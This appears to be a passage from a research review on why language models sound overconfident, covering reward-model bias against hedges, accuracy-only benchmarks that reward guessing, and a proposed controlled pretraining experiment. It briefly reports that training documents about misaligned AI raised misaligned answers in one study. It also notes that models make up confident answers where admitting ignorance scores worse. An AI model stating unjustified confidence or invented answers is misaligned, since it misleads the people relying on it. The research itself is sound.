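A small calculation shows why. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model without moving too far from where it started. If this training ran to completion, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to

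old probability × exp(reward / β),

where β sets how closely the model has to stay to its old behaviour. Suppose hedged answers earn 1 point less than unhedged ones and β is 0.5. The odds of hedging then shrink by a factor of e⁻² ≈ 0.135. A base model that hedged 30% of the time would become an assistant that hedges 5.5% of the time, and one that hedged 15% of the time would end up at 2.3%. (These numbers are invented.)

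The base models differed by 15 percentage points, but the assistants differ by only about 3. Pretraining still has an effect, since the first model's odds of hedging are still about 2.4 times the second's, but detecting it takes far more samples. Someone who sees only an assistant that hedges 5.5% of the time can't tell whether its base model hedged much more often or at the same rate.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, also affects tone. It moves the model's rate of hedging closer to that of the examples, which may be written by people or another model. To separate these influences, researchers can compare a base model with its tuned version, test checkpoints saved after each stage of training, or have a reward model score the same answer with and without a hedge.

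### Preference data and reward models

The early evidence that RLHF discourages hedging came from Zhou and colleagues, who found more hedges than boosters in base models and the reverse after RLHF. In the GPT-3 family, they also tested text-davinci-002, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. It still used more hedges than boosters, which suggests that the reversal came from RLHF. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a newer base model than the base model they tested. The smallest Llama 2 chat model, with 7 billion parameters, was also an exception to the pattern, using more hedges than boosters even after RLHF.

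To look for a cause, they used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score responses, in 30 common wordings, to questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" Plain responses averaged 4.03, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. A language model trained on these scores would learn to drop both boosters and hedges, leaving mostly bare assertions.

The bias was much weaker in the reward model's training data. Zhou and colleagues searched four preference datasets and found hedges in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). In direct comparisons, hedged texts won about 9% less often than plain ones.

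Reward models usually learn to score answers so that a gap of *g* points means a 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ) chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. The gap of 5.9 points between plain and hedged responses would then mean that people prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time, far more often than the datasets support. The test may have exaggerated the gap. Zhou and colleagues describe the responses as openings such as "I think it's", and a reward model may treat an unfinished hedge differently from a complete answer that contains one.

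The datasets also can't show that people disliked the hedges themselves. Someone who hedges may know less about the subject, so hedged answers may have lost because their content was worse. A better test would have people choose between two versions of the same answer that differ only in hedging.

Later work mostly agrees that preference training makes models more confident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Leng and colleagues found that reward models often give higher scores to highly confident responses, whether or not they are correct. Xiao and colleagues attributed the overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which a model trained to produce the preferred answer puts nearly all its probability on one answer. The reward-model bias could change only how a model words its answers,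 but preference collapse would also make its repeated answers more alike, and so raise its internal confidence.

Preference training can also make a model hedge more, as it did for the image-describing model. Whether it increases or reduces hedging depends on what the preferences reward.

### Base models and their tuned versions

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open models with their base versions on the multiple-choice test MMLU. They ran each tuned model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's text from the assistant's. The table gives the expected calibration error of the probabilities each model assigned to the answer letters.

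| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Calibration became worse in all six models, although tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points. Tuning accounts for about five-sixths of the total increase in calibration error, and the chat template for the rest. The increase ranged from about 0.05 for the larger Llama model to 0.36 for the smaller Gemma model, so post-training doesn't have a standard effect that an investigator could subtract.

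The chat template also affected how models judged answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed tuned models a question with an answer already filled in, either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message, and had them rate their confidence in it. Ratings averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on the rating method, when the answer was in the assistant's turn. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 8 to 22 points. Only one of a question's four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Totals averaged 198% to 315% for answers in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% for answers in the user's message.

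The researchers call this "ownership bias", but they had placed every option in the assistant's turn, including wrong ones that the model might never have chosen. In the version with percentages, the wording also changed from "the answer" to "your answer". The bias might have begun in pretraining, because people in written conversations tend to stand by what they have said. Still, the result shows that the same model can express quite different levels of confidence in the same answer, depending on the format.

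#### When stated confidence and calibration diverge

Tuning can raise a model's stated confidence without making it less accurate. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with their base versions on three multiple-choice tests. In all nine comparisons, tuning raised the confidence that models stated as a percentage and worsened the calibration of their answer probabilities. But the calibration of the stated percentages improved in six.

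Llama 3.1 8B shows how this can happen. All the figures are percentages.

| Test | Version | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration error of probabilities | Calibration error of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | Base | 82.2 | 49.2 | 8.0 | 33.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | Tuned | 82.2 | 90.4 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| MMLU | Base | 64.1 | 48.2 | 0.5 | 16.6 |
| MMLU | Tuned | 68.4 | 91.8 | 5.9 | 23.7 |

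The base model's stated confidence was about 50% on both tests, and the tuned model's was about 90%. The higher figure happened to be closer to actual accuracy on the easy test but was further from it on the harder one. Across all nine comparisons, the base models averaged 54% stated confidence and 72% accuracy, while the tuned models averaged 80% and 75%. Base models aren't trained to follow instructions, though, so their low ratings may partly reflect a failure to follow the request.

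Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, by contrast, found that tuning made stated confidence less well calibrated for every model. The two studies tested confidence differently, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Proskurina and colleagues had models rate only the answer they had picked, which was usually right, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had them rate all four options, three of which were always wrong. A model that always gave 90% confidence would be off by 15 points in the first test if it picked the right answer 75% of the time, but by 65 points in the second, where only 25% of the options are right.

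Proskurina and colleagues also had each model write five explanations for each answer it chose. After tuning, the five were more alike in all nine comparisons. The researchers checked one test further, and this was still true when the tuned and untuned versions chose the same answer and wrote explanations of the same length. The variety of word pairs within the explanations sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Tuned models therefore seem to repeat themselves more across attempts. The researchers didn't count hedges, so we don't know whether the explanations sounded surer.

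#### Differences in style

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, researchers gave 16 models the first 500 words of human texts and compared the continuations with the originals on six scales of style. A base version of Llama 3.1 matched human writing best overall. One scale runs from "involved" writing, with many uses of "you" and verbs such as "believe", to "informational" writing. Most models were more informational than the human authors. In the scheme behind this scale, hedges and boosters both count as signs of involved writing, so the shift could mean that models use fewer of both, but the researchers didn't report either count separately.

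The same study shows that a prompt can change a model's style considerably. When GPT-3.5 received ChatGPT's long system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation) instead of a short request to continue the text, its style was closer to GPT-4's than to its own with the short prompt. The comparison of base and tuned models has a related weakness, because only the tuned models received an instruction to continue the text.

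Newer base models may not isolate the effect of human-written web text either. The researchers singled out davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as probably the last in its family trained on data without other models' output. Later web crawls contain chatbot text, and some developers, including those of Olmo 3, add instructions and question answering near the end of pretraining. A recent base model may therefore already sound partly like an assistant, so comparing it with its tuned version could understate the effect of assistant-style text.

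### Why models guess

The best-known explanation for confident mistakes involves both stages of training. Kalai and colleagues set it out in 2025, and a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*.

The first part of the argument concerns pretraining, and it assumes a corpus with no false statements at all. Anyone can use a language model to sort statements into true and false by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements. They then test this sorter on a mixture in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and prove that

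error rate of the model's writing ≥ 2 × error rate of the sorter − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements and δ measures a mismatch between the model and its training text. Specifically, δ is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the text.

For example, a birthday that never appears in the corpus has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information might give each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364. The sorter then rejects every date, so it misclassifies all the true statements, which make up half the mixture. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. By the formula, the model will be wrong at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 ≈ 99.7% of the time when it names a date. This matches the error rate of a random guess, which would be wrong 364 times out of 365.

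The next premise is that δ stays small in pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling would lower the training loss. Nakkiran and colleagues make a similar argument. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no mistakes, but its δ would be large because people don't write that way, and further pretraining would push it back towards naming dates.

The last premise is that many facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from regularities, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a corpus helps estimate how many others never appear. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the corpus includes many admissions of ignorance, so adding cautious text wouldn't by itself remove these errors.

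Post-training could correct errors from pretraining, but most benchmarks reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of guessing correctly, guessing earns 0.3 points on average under the usual scoring, while abstaining earns none. If a wrong answer lost 3 points, guessing would average 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, and the model would do better to abstain unless it was more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating such penalties in the question so that a model can take them into account.

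The *Nature* paper also tested a method for reducing errors. Four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained whenever their two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers for every model, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer who judged models by accuracy alone would have a reason to reject the method.

The argument explains well why models make up specific answers when they could admit ignorance, but it explains much less about their tone. A test that marks answers right or wrong would normally give one point to both "I think it's Nouakchott" and "It's definitely Nouakchott", so it rewards giving an answer but not sounding sure of it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" leave out degrees of uncertainty. Accuracy tests alone can't explain why "I think" disappears,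 though a reward model that penalises hedges could.

The pretraining part doesn't predict tone either. It predicts that a base model will invent some birthdays, which the model could introduce with "perhaps" or state flatly. A model that copied the style of its sources would state them flatly, because obituaries and encyclopedias rarely hedge dates. The base models that Chen and colleagues tested didn't clearly hedge more on unfamiliar questions, so post-training can't be the only cause of unhedged mistakes.

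### Tracing stated confidence to training documents

Researchers with access to a model's training data can also look for documents that may have influenced its confidence. Xia and colleagues developed a method called TracVC to do this. They applied it to the OLMo models, whose developers publish their data, and to a version of Llama 3.1 with public post-training data. They wanted to know whether a model's confidence in an answer comes from text about the subject or from unrelated text that expresses confidence.

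Each model first answered about 4,800 factual questions and gave the probability, from 0 to 1, that its answer was correct. For every answer, a keyword search retrieved ten training documents that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a probability and the model's reply. For example, a question about the prisoner who escaped from Alcatraz would bring up ten documents about the escape and ten that use words like "confidence" and "probability".

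Next, they estimated how much each document had influenced the stated confidence. The gradient of the loss on a text is the direction in which training on that text would adjust the model. Xia and colleagues calculated one gradient for the document and another for the full exchange, including the stated confidence, and measured the angle between them:

influence = (*g*₁ · *g*₂) / (‖*g*₁‖ ‖*g*₂‖).

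The score is 1 if training on the two texts would push the model in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Finally, they compared each of the ten documents about the subject with each of the ten about confidence, which gives 100 contests per question. They divided the subject documents' wins by the confidence documents' wins, so a ratio above 1 means the subject documents won more often. The percentages in the table are the subject documents' share of wins.

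| Model | Pretraining documents | Post-training documents |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 (43%) | 0.80 (44%) |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 (53%) | 1.72 (63%) |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 (53%) | 1.22 (55%) |

Xia and colleagues conclude that OLMo2-13B may imitate the language of confidence without learning when confidence is justified. But a share of 43% isn't far from an even split, and when they averaged the model's influence scores instead of counting wins, documents about the subject scored higher than documents about confidence.

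Xia and colleagues also tested checkpoints from three stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The later stages raised the ratio in OLMo-7B and Llama but not in the two OLMo 2 models, and they rarely moved it across 1. Xia and colleagues suggest that pretraining may therefore determine which kind of document dominates. This is possible, but their earliest checkpoint had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which could have had the same effect. Testing the base models would help show which stage is responsible.

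A high score indicates that training the finished model on the document now would push it in a similar direction. It doesn't show that the document caused the model's confidence, or that the model would have stated a different number without it. Xia and colleagues note that scores for individual documents can be noisy and sometimes poorly predict what happens when researchers retrain a model without those documents. Thousands of other documents could have had the same effect as the one retrieved.

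One weakness of the method is that sharing words with the exchange can raise a document's score. Xia and colleagues calculated gradients only for the part of the model that represents individual input words, where a document mainly affects the words it contains, and the keyword search had already chosen documents for their shared words. When they left the stated confidence out of the calculation, the ratios hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the scores depend little on the particular level of confidence the model expressed.

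The pretraining documents came from an index of Dolma v1.7, an open corpus. The OLMo 2 models were trained mostly on a different collection of web pages, the DCLM corpus, so some of the retrieved documents may not have been in their training data.

### Certainty and doubt inside the model

Two studies from 2026 looked for the internal parts of a model that make it sound sure. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short logic puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. The model should answer that the pencil is in the blue box if the story rules out red and white, but only that it might be if the story rules out just white. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the uncertain puzzles when it answered in words, 27% when "I don't know" was an option, and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

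The researchers then separated the model's internal activity into features, recurring patterns that tend to respond to particular kinds of input. Answers that expressed certainty came from a large set of features that were active in both kinds of puzzle, while "might" and "could" depended on a few features specific to uncertainty. Strengthening 20 of these uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 answers that had wrongly sounded certain. Suppressing the same features in correctly hedged answers removed the hedging altogether. But suppressing the 20 features most specific to certainty did not change the answers that expressed certainty.

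Certainty seems to be the default in this model, with doubt appearing only when something overrides that default. Pretraining could produce this default, because most claims in ordinary text have no hedges, but so could a reward model that scores unhedged claims higher. The study covers one small tuned model and doesn't include its base version, so it can't separate these explanations.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced most of the inflated confidence in two tuned models to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. The models, each with about 3 billion parameters, answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers substituted the right one and tracked what changed inside the model. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the models'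 measured preference for high ratings. Adjusting ten components cut the calibration error on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other.

One reason for the difference may be that Zhao and colleagues traced numerical ratings, while Mazzaccara and colleagues first found their features in the choice between words such as "is" and "might". When Mazzaccara and colleagues strengthened the same 20 features during numerical ratings, they corrected only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings. Zhao and colleagues also searched for components using only cases where substituting the right answer made the model *less* confident, and those cases may not be typical. If models produce numbers and hedges in partly different ways, studies of stated percentages, including TracVC, may reveal little about how training text affects hedging.

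### Changing the hedges without changing the answers

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* provides the clearest evidence that later training can alter tone on its own. Its method trained three tuned models on their own answers with matching hedges added. It used ten sampled answers to each of 5,654 factual questions, and hedges that ranged from "impossible" to "certain". Preparing the data took about 15 hours, and training took two and a half hours on a single chip.

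For OLMo2-13B, faithfulness rose from 0.52 to 0.78, where a model that always sounds certain would be expected to score 0.5. Asking the original model to express its uncertainty raised faithfulness only to 0.58. Faithfulness also improved on two sets of questions that the researchers hadn't used for training. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, and the mix of names and places the model gave as answers barely changed.

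A few hours of training can therefore replace the way a model hedges without changing most of its answers. Ordinary post-training could do the same unintentionally, so two models pretrained on very different corpora could end up sounding alike.

But the researchers ignored hedges when they compared answers, and some of their hedges change a sentence's meaning. After training, 34% of the answers on the main test used "impossible" and another 20% used "almost impossible". A reader would take "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us" as a denial rather than a tentative answer. Yet such a sentence would count as correct if it named the right director, because the researchers measured accuracy only by checking whether the right name appeared somewhere in the response.

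## Designing an experiment that isolates the effect

When Myntti and colleagues trained models on different registers, the topics changed along with the tone. The models that Chen and colleagues compared also differed in language and size. A cleaner experiment would train identical models on versions of the same documents that differ only in how firmly they state their claims. The proposed design below does this, and most of its steps fix a known fault in earlier experiments.

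### Five versions of the same documents

Researchers call each version an arm, as in a medical trial. Here is how three claims from one document might look in each arm:

| Arm | Reliable claim | Less reliable claim | Claim that already has a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Magnesium is a mineral. | It improves sleep. | It may ease cramps. |
| Rewritten control | Magnesium is a mineral. | It makes sleep better. | It may relieve cramps. |
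| Hedges removed | Magnesium is a mineral. | It improves sleep. | It eases cramps. |
| Random hedges | Magnesium is probably a mineral. | It improves sleep. | It may ease cramps. |
| Matched hedges | Magnesium is a mineral. | It probably improves sleep. | It may ease cramps. |

The experiment needs the control because a language model has to make the edits, and its rewriting can affect training in ways unrelated to certainty. Any difference between the unedited arm and the control comes from rewriting alone. Comparing the control with the arm that has no hedges and with the arm that has random hedges shows whether the amount of hedging in the training text changes the amount in the model's output.

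The last comparison is between random and matched hedges. Both arms contain the same number of each added hedge, and only the positions differ. The SYNTH experiment didn't allow this comparison, because its version without confidence symbols also lacked the rest of the reasoning notes.

### Learning a tone or learning a signal

A model trained on more hedges might simply hedge more often, whatever the question. That would be learning a tone. It might instead learn to hedge when an answer is likely to be wrong, which would be learning a signal. These invented hedging rates, in percent of answers, show why an overall rate can't tell the two apart:

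| Arm and outcome | Reliable subjects | Less reliable subjects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten control | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Random hedges | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Matched hedges, model learns only a tone | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Matched hedges, model learns a signal | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The investigator should make the matched arm first, then produce the random arm by shuffling the added hedges among other claims in the same register and broad topic. Without this restriction, if most unreliable claims were in forum posts, the matched arm would have more hedges in forums and the random arm more in encyclopedias.

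It is hard to know how reliable each claim on the web is. A fact-checking model could estimate this, but its mistakes would make the matched arm more like the random one. An investigator could avoid this problem by planting facts in documents about invented towns. For some towns, 19 of 20 documents would give the same founding year, and for others only 12 of 20 would. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) used a similar method, with training text in which each problem appeared exactly twice, once with the correct answer and once with a corrupted one.

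A model that copied these frequencies would give the majority answer 95% of the time for the first group and 60% for the second. Its uncertainty would then follow the reliability of its training text, which can't be assumed for a model trained on web pages. The hedges could also vary in strength. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a list that pairs each hedge with the range of confidence language models assign to it, so the investigator could pick one that suits a claim with 60% agreement.

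Still, the model might only memorise which town names appear near "probably". To check, the investigator should leave some of the unreliable towns without hedges in every arm. A model that hedges more about these towns has connected hedging with uncertainty in general. If it doesn't hedge more about them, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may be copying the unhedged wording of those documents.

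*Alignment Pretraining* shows why it matters to also test on questions that the added documents don't cover. Adding documents about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 51% on questions the documents covered, but the rate stayed at 40% on questions without matching documents.

### Keeping the edits small

Full rewrites change too much to isolate the effect of hedging. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) found that 84% of the lines in natural documents were prose, compared with 49% after a model rewrote them as tutorials. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), which set no length limit for its rewriting model, notes that length can change too.

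For the two arms with added hedges, the editing model should therefore only insert words. It can change "improves" to "probably improves", but not to "may improve". *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) used this type of instruction, telling a model to keep every original word in order and leave the facts alone. A simple program can check that the original words are all still there and in order. One hedge per sentence should look natural, since Liu and Cohan found that the models they checked mostly used about one even without being told to.

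Removing hedges can't follow such a strict rule, because "may ease" has to become "eases". The editor could start from the 12 entries on van Nuenen and Sachdeva's list, which include "might", "perhaps" and "seem*", and skip uses that aren't hedges, like the month of May. Someone should then read a sample to see how many hedges remain.

The control needs about as many edits as the other arms, and those edits should add about as many words as the hedges do. Rewriting models often change certainty even when told not to, so the investigator should run every control edit past Belem and colleagues' pairwise judge and discard any it rates as firmer or weaker than the original. The editing model should also sample its output, because always choosing the most likely word changed certainty more often in their tests.

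### How many outputs to sample

The GPT-2 models hedged in about 4% of their answers. Suppose the investigator wants to detect a rise to 6%, which is what a model would show if it copied its text exactly and the text had half as many hedges again. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of independent outputs needed from each arm is

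*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.06 − 0.04)² ≈ 1,860.

But answers to the same question tend to be alike, so 30 samples per question tell the investigator less than 30 different questions would. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1),

where *m* is the number of samples per question and ρ is how strongly they correlate. With 30 samples and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 0.1 × 29 = 3.9. The investigator then needs about 1,860 × 3.9 ≈ 7,250 outputs per arm, from 242 questions.

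By the same calculation, the 300 answers that each GPT-2 model gave to ten familiar questions were equivalent to about 77 independent ones. The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, and a pilot should measure it. If new questions are easy to write, using more of them with fewer samples each is more efficient. With ten samples per question, about 3,530 outputs from 354 questions would be enough.

The models from every arm should answer the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question. Some questions draw more hedges than others from any model, and pairing the answers cancels out this variation. In one of Miller's examples, pairing reduces the variance of the difference between models by a third.

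Testing for a signal takes slightly more data, because the investigator has to compare two gaps. In the invented example, the gap between less reliable and reliable subjects is 4 points in the matched arm and zero in the random arm. Detecting that difference takes about 1,100 independent outputs for each kind of subject in each arm, or about 4,300 if the investigator samples each question 30 times.

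The experiment has four planned comparisons, which makes a false positive more likely. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, includes Holm's correction, which limits this risk by requiring the smallest of the four p-values to be below 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125. Keeping 80% power at that level would require about 40% more outputs.

### Why each arm needs several training runs

These calculations cover only chance differences between outputs of one model. Two models trained on identical text also differ if they use different random seeds, because the seed sets the starting weights and the order of the documents. Sampling a million outputs from each of two models trained on different text would measure the difference between them precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the text caused that difference.

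The differences can be large at the scale this experiment would use. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), benchmark scores varied widely across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The scores still varied substantially when the models were trained on the data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, give a formula for the smallest gap that an experiment can detect with 80% power:

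smallest gap = 2.80 × σ × √(2/*k*),

where *k* is the number of runs per arm and σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same arm. They also show what can happen when researchers pick out the largest difference they see. In their fine-tuning experiments on mathematics, the biggest effect of training order was 0.062, above the 0.054 that three runs could detect. When they repeated the whole comparison twice, they got +0.010 and −0.015.

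If the hedging rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, one run per arm could detect only gaps of at least 4 points, and three runs per arm could detect gaps of at least 2.3 points. Sampling 7,250 outputs from each run adds an error of about 0.5 points, which raises the total standard deviation to 1.12 points. Five runs per arm could then detect a gap of about 2 points, which is the size of the rise from 4% to 6%.

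The 1-point figure is invented, and guessing is risky, so the experimenter should estimate the real one from the first few control runs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) first estimated the noise in its results without repeating any runs and got 0.0102. Repeated runs gave 0.0036, about a third as much.

Five runs can be enough for a clear answer. *ReScraper* (2026) trained five 400-million-parameter models on each of two corpora, and the worst model from one corpus scored higher than the best from the other. Each run should also use a fresh sample of documents, shared across all five arms, because the choice of documents affected scores about as much as the training seed in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026).

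### Model size, cost and later training

The models need to be large enough to learn a signal. In the SYNTH experiments, confidence symbols predicted accuracy in a model with 321 million parameters but not in one with 56 million. One billion parameters and 100 billion tokens would leave a comfortable margin. These are also the largest settings in *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on 25 corpora.

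All 25 runs together should take about 13,000 hours on H100 chips, less than one main run in *Alignment Pretraining*. Each of those runs trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and took about 20,000 hours, which was too much compute for the researchers to repeat runs with different seeds. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a run of the proposed size should take about 530 hours.

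A pilot could use even less compute. The investigator would train five models on unedited text for the first 90% of the tokens, then make five copies of each model and finish training each copy on a different arm. This takes about as much compute as seven full runs, and the editing model has to process only the last 10 billion tokens. In *Alignment Pretraining*, documents added only near the end changed the base models more than documents added throughout. The pilot might therefore exaggerate the effect of hedges spread across a whole corpus, and the investigator would need full runs to confirm any effect.

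The investigator should measure four outcomes in every model:

- **Marker rate**, with separate figures for hedges, boosters and bare assertions, in continuations from several registers.
- **Calibration**, including whether hedged answers are wrong more often than others.
- **Faithfulness**, from repeated answers about the planted facts.
- **Benchmark accuracy**, to check that the edits haven't made the model worse in general.

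Measuring both how often the model hedges and how consistent its repeated answers are can separate a change in wording from a change in what the model knows. If random hedges in the training data make the model hedge more but its answers stay just as consistent, it has learned only to sound less sure. If its answers also become less consistent, the hedges may have weakened its knowledge of the facts.

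After these tests, every model should go through the same post-training, with the same examples in the same order, and then take the tests again. In *Alignment Pretraining*, all four models learned from the same 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Most of the benefit of adding documents about well-behaved AI survived. But the model that had seen extra documents about misaligned AI ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, although before post-training it had been more misaligned on the questions the documents covered. Testing only the finished assistants would have led to the wrong conclusion about the base models.

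Post-training can also make a surviving difference hard to detect. If it multiplied the odds of hedging by 0.135, as in the earlier invented example, rates of 4% and 6% would fall to about 0.56% and 0.86%. Detecting that gap would take about 12,600 independent outputs per arm, nearly seven times as many as before. The odds ratio between the arms would still be about 1.5, so the investigator should compare odds ratios, not percentage-point gaps, before and after post-training.

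The investigator can avoid sampling so many outputs by asking the assistants to hedge when unsure, or by using Kissling and colleagues' method to compare the probabilities of hedged and unhedged claims.

### Filters, register weights and dropped domains

People who build datasets usually turn a quality filter on or off, change the weight of a register, or drop a source such as Reddit, and they rarely edit individual claims. The experiment should include these dataset-level changes as extra arms to measure how much a realistic decision changes a model's tone.

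Some of the models needed for this experiment already exist. Magnusson and colleagues released models trained on an open corpus with and without Reddit, and on web text filtered in several ways. At the largest model size, they did three training runs on each version of the data. They tested only benchmark accuracy, which varied between runs on the same corpus with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. Researchers could measure hedging in these models without training new ones.

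Such comparisons don't separate the effect of tone from the effect of topic, and neither do comparisons between registers. A model trained without Reddit might hedge less about a video game because it was trained on fewer cautious statements or because it was trained on less text about games.

Matching helps separate these explanations. When the investigator drops Reddit posts about games, other pages about games should replace them. To test a filter, the investigator can use the kind of comparison corpus that Wettig and colleagues built, matching websites as well as topics and formats. Any remaining difference comes from which pages the filter selects within a topic and source.

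Even matched pages can differ in length or quality, so another arm would be useful. The investigator could add or remove hedges in the filtered corpus until each register has the same hedging rate as before filtering. If a model trained on this corpus hedges as much as one trained on the unfiltered corpus, the filter probably changed the model's tone by changing those hedging rates.

The practical arms can share training runs. Three choices, such as filter on or off, ordinary or changed register weights, and Reddit in or out, give eight combinations. Training each combination twice takes 16 runs and gives eight runs at each setting of every choice. Testing each choice separately against a shared baseline would take 32 runs for the same precision. The combined design also shows whether one choice changes the effect of another, for example whether dropping Reddit matters less when the filter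 has already removed most forum posts.

### Which results would count

The investigator should write down in advance what would support or refute each step from web page to assistant. The first step, whether readers prefer assertive writing, needs studies of readers, not training runs. The criteria below could be used for the other steps. The thresholds are judgment calls, and the intervals are 95% confidence intervals.

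| Step | Comparison | Supports the step | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection carries readers' preference into the corpus | Text chosen by two filters, one trained on top-voted posts and one on random posts from the same forum | Hedging rates, corrected for detection errors, differ by more than 5% | The interval excludes a 5% difference |
| The corpus sets the base model's tone | Random hedges and control | The interval for the rise in hedging is above zero | The interval excludes a 2-point rise |
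| The base model learns a signal | Matched and random hedges | The matched arm has a larger gap in hedging between unreliable and reliable subjects | The interval excludes a gap 4 points larger |
| The tone survives post-training | Random hedges and control, after identical post-training | The interval for the odds ratio is above 1 | The interval excludes a ratio of 1.25 |

The first comparison requires two filters and a careful count, but no language model training. Both sets of posts come from one forum so that they differ only in votes, whereas the examples for the DCLM classifier differ in other ways.

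A statistically insignificant result doesn't by itself refute a step. If the interval for the rise in hedging runs from −1 to 3 points, the experiment was too small to be conclusive. An interval from 0.2 to 1.7 meets both criteria, which would mean the effect is real but smaller than 2 points.

### When to change the data

A developer whose assistant sounds too sure should first put the same questions to its base model. If the base model hedges more on its wrong answers and the assistant doesn't, the developer should change the later training, because the base model has already learned what a better corpus could teach it. Training a model on its own answers with matching hedges takes only hours. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes another approach.

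Changing the pretraining data makes sense if the base model doesn't hedge in the right places, hedges matched to the evidence work better than random ones, and the improvement lasts through post-training. The developer should look for text that hedges where the evidence is weak, rather than text that simply hedges often. Adding more forum posts, for example, might only teach the model to use "I think" as a polite phrase. If the improvement disappears after post-training, the developer should change post-training instead.

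Someone who publishes a corpus for others doesn't control the post-training. Adding matched hedges could still be worthwhile, even if some kinds of post-training erase the benefit, as long as the edits don't lower accuracy.

If random hedges raise the hedging rate and matched hedges do no better, adding hedges to the corpus would only add noise. If a model that is right 70% of the time hedges 100 more answers at random, about 70 of those answers will be correct. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people looked up about 90% of the answers that began with a hedge. At that rate, users would needlessly check 63 correct answers, along with 27 wrong ones. If only 40 of the hedged answers were correct, users would check 36 correct answers and 54 wrong ones.
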